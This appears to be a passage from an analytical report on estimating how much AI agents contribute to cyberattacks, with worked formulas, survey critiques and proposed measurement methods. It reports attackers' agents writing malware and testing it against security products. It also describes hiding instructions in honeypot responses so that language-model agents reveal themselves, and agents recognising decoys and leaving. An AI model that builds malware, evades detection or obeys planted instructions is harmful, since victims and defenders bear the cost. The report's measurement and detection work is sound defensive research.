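In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker developing malware on a device inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the attacker used about a dozen AI agents to write malicious programs and test them against security products, including Sophos' own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did in days work that would have taken a person weeks. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

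Sophos could prove AI was involved only because the attacker had left the development framework on a device Sophos could examine. It found no evidence of AI inside the finished malware, so later victims would have seen ordinary malware. If the attacker had worked on a home computer, Sophos would probably have recorded the ransomware attacks as not involving AI. The company believes AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can directly show.

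Investigators who do find traces of an agent may find them in only part of an attack. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that the security firm Bitdefender investigated in 2026. Some parts showed a person at the keyboard, and others showed an agent working in a loop. A yes-or-no label for AI use would put this attack in the same category as one that an agent carried out almost alone.

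Vulnerability records also lack a standard CVE label for AI's role. Markovic reports that some AI-found flaws have no CVE entry because cloud providers often fix them on their own servers without requesting a number. Such a flaw can't appear in CISA's catalog, even if someone exploited it before it was fixed.

### Other causes of a rise or fall

Defenders' use of AI can raise the number of recorded attacks even when attackers' behavior hasn't changed. In one two-week period, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events on its customers' systems to 81,573 serious alerts, and it says AI models can cut the investigation of familiar attack patterns from hours to minutes. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, 20 of them from real intrusions, but has time to check only a random half. It will find about ten intrusions. If an agent lets the team check every alert, it will find all 20. The effect would be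 smaller in practice because analysts check the most worrying alerts first.

Better cataloguing can also raise counts of exploited flaws when exploitation hasn't increased. Attackers might exploit 20 flaws in obscure products each year. If only ten of the first year's flaws have CVE numbers but all 20 of the second year's do, CISA could list ten flaws the first year and 20 the second.

Wars also lead to cyberattacks, some of which involve AI. APT28, a Russian state group, attacked Ukraine with PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queried a language model while running. This counts as AI-assisted, but because of the war, the group would probably have attacked the same targets with ordinary malware.

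Ransomware gangs respond to how often victims pay. In the surveys behind Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), the share of organisations that paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. A gang that wanted ten payments would have needed about 13 victims in 2024 and 17 in 2026. Gangs might therefore attack about a third more organisations to maintain their income, which would be unrelated to AI, or some might give up. In Verizon's data, the share of victims who pay is much lower, at 31%, but has also declined.

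Depending on the survey, software exploitation can appear to be rising or falling relative to other causes of attacks, so the trend could be cited as evidence for or against an effect of AI agents. Verizon found that exploited flaws had become the most common way into an organisation. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos' survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, found that exploited flaws were no longer the most common root cause, after three years in first place.

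The number of break-ins also depends on how many devices are poorly protected. An attacker using commercial AI tools broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks, according to Sophos. If twice as many owners had left the same openings, the attacker might have broken into 1,200 with the same tools.

It is hard to account for some of these causes by comparing attackers who had agents with similar attackers who did not, because agents became available almost everywhere at once. Criminals on forums started using Claude for coding at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Defenders adopted agents too, which can hide an effect on attackers. If agents increased attempted break-ins by 30% and defenders' agents stopped 23% of them, the number of successful break-ins would stay about the same.

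### Calculating the attributable share

The attributable share is the fraction of incidents that would not have happened without AI. Suppose there are *N* incidents and attackers used AI in a fraction *q* of them, or *qN* incidents. If AI multiplied the rate of such attacks by *R*, the same attackers would have carried out only *qN*/*R* without it. Subtracting this from *qN* and dividing by *N* gives

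attributable share = *q*(1 − 1/*R*)

If *R* is 1, the attackers would have done just as much without AI, and the share is zero. If *R* is 2, half of the AI-assisted incidents would not have happened without AI. The share can't exceed *q*, however large *R* is.

Rapid7 found AI in an operational role in 8% of the threat reporting it tracked. If AI was also involved in 8% of incidents (*q* = 8%), at most 8% of incidents are attributable to AI. But if investigators detect only a quarter of AI use, *q* is actually 32%, and with *R* = 2 the attributable share is 16%.

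| Portion of AI use that investigators detect | *q* | Share if *R* = 1.1 | Share if *R* = 2 | Share if *R* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 0.7% | 4% | 6% |
| Half | 16% | 1.5% | 8% | 13% |
| A quarter | 32% | 3% | 16% | 26% |

Only the 8% comes from data, and it is a share of reports, not incidents. The detection rates and the values of *R* are guesses. The table is useful mainly for showing how much the guesses matter, since the largest result is more than 35 times the smallest.

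The attributable share is also easy to confuse with AI's share of an increase. Suppose again that break-ins rise from 100 last year to 140 this year, and that about 22 of the 140 (16%) would not have happened without AI. If AI caused none of last year's break-ins, it accounts for 22 of the 40 extra ones, or more than half of the increase.

### What *R* depends on

Saving a lot of time on one part of an attack may have only a small effect on *R*. Suppose an attacker used to spend 21 days building tools for each campaign and 63 days finding victims, breaking in and collecting money. If agents cut the time spent building tools to three days, the whole campaign takes 66 days instead of 84. The attacker can then run about 27% more campaigns, so *R* is about 1.27, even though building tools is seven times as fast.

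*R* can be close to 1 even when AI plays an obvious part in the crime. In a DragonForce ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to write an analysis of the stolen data, which they then used to pressure the victim into paying. Using AI for the analysis may have made the extortion more effective, and so encouraged future attacks, but it can't have caused this break-in, which had already happened.

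*R* could be very large for a different attacker. Someone who couldn't have attacked anyone without an agent would otherwise have had a rate of zero, so all of their attacks would be extra. The *R* in the formula is an average over all AI-assisted attackers, weighted by how many attacks each would have carried out without AI, so a few prolific newcomers could raise it considerably.

The formula also assumes that AI affects only the attackers who use it. In the BeyondTrust case, a defender's agent found the flaw, and six groups attacked after its disclosure. If those groups used no AI, their attacks would not count towards *q*, even if some would not have happened without the agent's discovery. The 8% limit therefore doesn't cover every way AI can cause attacks. It also leaves out flaws that agents write into new software.

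Competition between attackers can make the formula overstate AI's effect. If an attacker with an agent breaks into a clinic on Monday, but a gang without one would have broken in on Thursday, the clinic would have suffered a breach either way. The formula also leaves out the break-ins that defenders' agents prevent, so it doesn't measure AI's net effect on the number of attacks.

### The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew

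Researchers from MIT's Sloan business school and the cybersecurity company Safe Security published a much larger estimate in an April 2025 working paper. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events (80.83%) to groups that used AI.

They reached this figure by classifying gangs such as LockBit as AI users and then counting all of each gang's recorded attacks, without establishing whether AI played a part in each one. If a gang had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks would still be counted as involving AI.

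Some of the labels also had weak support. For Akira, which contributed 314 events from 2024, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page with a title describing the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The total of 2,811 covers only ten ransomware groups, listed in a table in the paper, whose events for 2024 add up to exactly that number. Removing two of the groups, Play and Medusa, leaves 2,272. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by these ten, and it leaves out attacks by every other gang. If all gangs had carried out a hypothetical 5,000 attacks that year, the same 2,272 would have been 45%. The table's title also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would have made the result 100%.

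Several outlets repeated the figure before security researchers criticized it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Beaumont monitors many of the groups and said the claims about them were untrue and presented without evidence. He also objected that the paper described Emotet as driven by AI, though the malware had not existed for years. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the paper's methods.

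MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated in response to recent reviews. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reports that the school planned a revised version. Michael Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using more AI, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but none of them depends on the 80% figure.

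The term "AI-driven" in the title suggests that AI caused the attacks. The 80% figure would not have shown this even if it had been correct, because it would only have been a value for *q*. If AI had increased these gangs' attacks by a tenth, the share of attacks attributable to AI would have been about 7%.

Similar figures have appeared since. Semperis reported that 84% of ransomware attacks in its 2026 survey "weaponized AI in some way", a figure CBS News repeated in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026), the respondents were organisations that had suffered disruptive ransomware attacks. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on another survey of victims.

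Victims know what happened to their own systems, but they rarely see how an attacker prepared. Some may have had a forensic report, while others may have inferred AI use from a well-written email. "In some way" could also include a phishing message written by a chatbot. The 84% and Rapid7's 8% could be consistent with the same attributable share. If *q* is 84% and *R* is 1.1, the share is about 8%, which is also the upper limit when *q* is 8%.

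### Looking for a jump after a model's release

One better approach is to measure the trend in attacks before a strong model comes out, extend that trend past the release date, and see whether the actual number of attacks jumps above it. This avoids having to determine whether AI was used in each attack, because the release date doesn't depend on how victims or investigators classify attacks.

The main assumption in attributing a jump in the data to a new AI model is that nothing else changed at about the same time. CISA's additions to its catalog grew rapidly from July 2026, shortly after it issued its new patching order on June 10. Nothing shows that the order changed which flaws CISA listed, but if it did, the resulting jump would look the same as one caused by a model released that summer. AI companies also release strong models so often that the effects of one could overlap with those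 of the next.

Attackers may not adopt a model as soon as it comes out. If a tenth of all attackers start using it each month and then attack twice as often, the number of attacks rises steadily, by 10% of its original level each month, rather than jumping when the model is released. That rise is hard to distinguish from growth that was already under way.

The counts are also small enough that chance could explain some quarterly changes. CISA added 75 flaws in the second quarter of 2026 and 100 in the third. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and flaws had arrived independently, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The rise from 51 in the third quarter of 2025 to 100 a year later is too large to explain this way, but a comparison over a whole year can't link the rise to one release.

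Doubters made an informal version of this argument when no wave of attacks followed GPT-5.5's public release. The absence of a wave is evidence against a large and immediate effect, but it is little help in judging whether there is a gradual one. No published study appears to have tested for either effect with a proper model of the earlier trend.

### Comparing open-source with closed software

Agents work better when they can read a program's source code. If agents have increased exploitation, the number of exploited flaws should have risen faster in open-source software than in closed software.

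Suppose exploited flaws rise from 20 to 40 a year in open-source products and from 30 to 45 in closed ones. If the open-source count would have risen by the same 50% without agents, it would have reached 30, and agents account for the other 10.

The weak point of comparing open and closed software is the assumption that agents did not affect exploitation of closed software. Mythos Preview built as many working exploits from Windows patches without the source code as from Firefox patches with it. If agents caused the entire increase in both groups, they would account for 35 extra exploited flaws, but the comparison would show only ten.

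Errors in the other direction are also possible. Defenders' agents have searched open-source projects heavily, so attackers have more published flaws to choose from. Those disclosures could make exploitation rise more in open-source software than in closed software, even if no attacker used an agent. Cloud providers also fix flaws without assigning CVE numbers, which would make the problem in closed software look smaller than it is.

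The public lists name the affected product, so researchers could try this comparison with existing data, though they would need to group products by how much attention defenders had given them. No study of AI's effect on attacks appears to have used this comparison yet.

### Decoys that can recognise an agent

A honeypot records everyone who attacks it, including people who never post on a forum or use a monitored AI service. To identify AI agents among the attackers, its owner could hide an instruction in the text it returns, such as a request to visit an unusual address. An ordinary scanner would ignore the instruction and a person would probably be suspicious of it, so a visitor that obeyed would probably be a language model.

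Most visitors to decoy servers do nothing that requires an AI agent. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Over 84 days between June and September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most of the interactions were automated searches for servers and the models on them, although some visitors tried to run their own code or install cryptocurrency miners.

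A few busy visitors strongly affected the number of interactions. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three to a given type of decoy. A study that counted requests could therefore report a surge because one person restarted a scanner. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four servers, so a study with a single decoy would miss many visitors.

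Agents might also recognise the decoy and leave. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents attack decoys in which language models simulated the servers of 16 web applications. The agents could stop if they thought they had found a decoy, and in most cases they did so well below 40% of the time. They sent these decoys an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for simpler decoys that followed fixed rules.

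This is encouraging because an agent that sends dozens of requests leaves plenty of activity to study. But Vero and colleagues knew that every attacker in their experiment was an agent, so their results don't show how well a decoy can distinguish agents from scripts and people on the open internet.

The results could also become misleading over time if better agents more often leave before the decoy can identify them. Suppose 10% of visitors are agents, and 30% of those agents leave too early to be identified. The recorded share of agents is then about 7%. If newer agents leave early 70% of the time, the recorded share falls to about 3%, and agent use appears to have dropped by more than half even though it has not changed.

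Some attackers who rely on agents would never trigger the test. For example, Bissa Scanner's attempts came from conventional code, so a decoy would have recorded it as an ordinary scanner.

### Matching AI companies' logs with incidents

AI companies have records that victims lack. If a company's logs show an account attacking a clinic on a certain day, the company and the incident responder investigating the clinic's break-in can compare findings.

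This could replace one of the guesses in the attributable-share calculation. Suppose the logs show 40 break-ins in which the attacker used AI, and responders had independently noticed AI in ten of them. The detection rate would be 25%, so if a responder noticed AI in 8% of its cases, the true share would be about 32%.

The estimate is right only if AI use is as easy to detect in attacks by people in the logs as in attacks by people outside them, which may not be true. People who run open models on their own machines or use stolen keys are already taking more care than Claude subscribers, so responders would probably notice AI in a smaller share of their attacks. The true value of *q* would then be higher than 32%.

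Bans could provide some evidence about *R*. If a group breaks into ten organisations a month until an AI company bans it, and five a month afterwards, AI may have doubled its rate. This estimate would be too low if the group switched to another model, and too high if it stopped for a while because it feared arrest. The attacker in the South Korean bank cases used models from several companies, so switching is a serious possibility.

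Outsiders can't currently do this matching with Anthropic's published study of banned accounts. According to *Attack navigator*, the company anonymised the data so that readers could not identify the attackers. This protects people Anthropic may have banned by mistake, but it also prevents responders from checking whether an account was used in a known intrusion. A trusted third party could compare the private records and publish only the totals.

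### A standard form for incidents

Responders could also record AI use consistently, on a form that should distinguish "we found no sign of AI" from "we did not look". Suppose that across 100 incident reports, responders confirmed AI use in eight, found no sign of it in 22, and did not look for it in 70. AI use would be confirmed in 8% of all reports but in 27% of those where responders looked. Without the distinction, readers would see only the 8% figure.

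*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) keeps unknown answers separate in this way. It contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents, including accidents, demonstrations and flaws as well as attacks. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among the 602 initial candidates, so several articles about the same event don't inflate the count.

Even a careful registry can't show how often such events happen. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24% involved actual harm. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that share to 40%. The result depended heavily on which websites supplied the records, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure rate. They also note that the registry lacks a count of deployed agents and a comparison with similar systems, so it can't be used to estimate what agents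 caused.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no security reporting standard for AI agents. It presents suggestions from 23 experts on what a report should contain, such as the agent's tools, its degree of autonomy and any changes to its memory. The proposal concerns attacks on an organisation's own agents, where the victim may have these records. A clinic attacked through Mailroom has no access to the attacker's agent and could not fill in most of such a report.

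Records can also disappear before anyone needs them. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues note may be too short for a slow attack. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage was 122 days, so some intrusions will go undetected for more than six months.

A standard form would improve estimates of *q* only if investigators could recognise AI use when they looked for it, and the Sophos case suggests they often can't. The form would not provide an estimate of *R*, because a victim doesn't know what the attacker would have done without an agent. A new reporting duty can also raise the count by itself, so responders would need to run the old and new systems side by side for a year to see how much of any increase came from the form.
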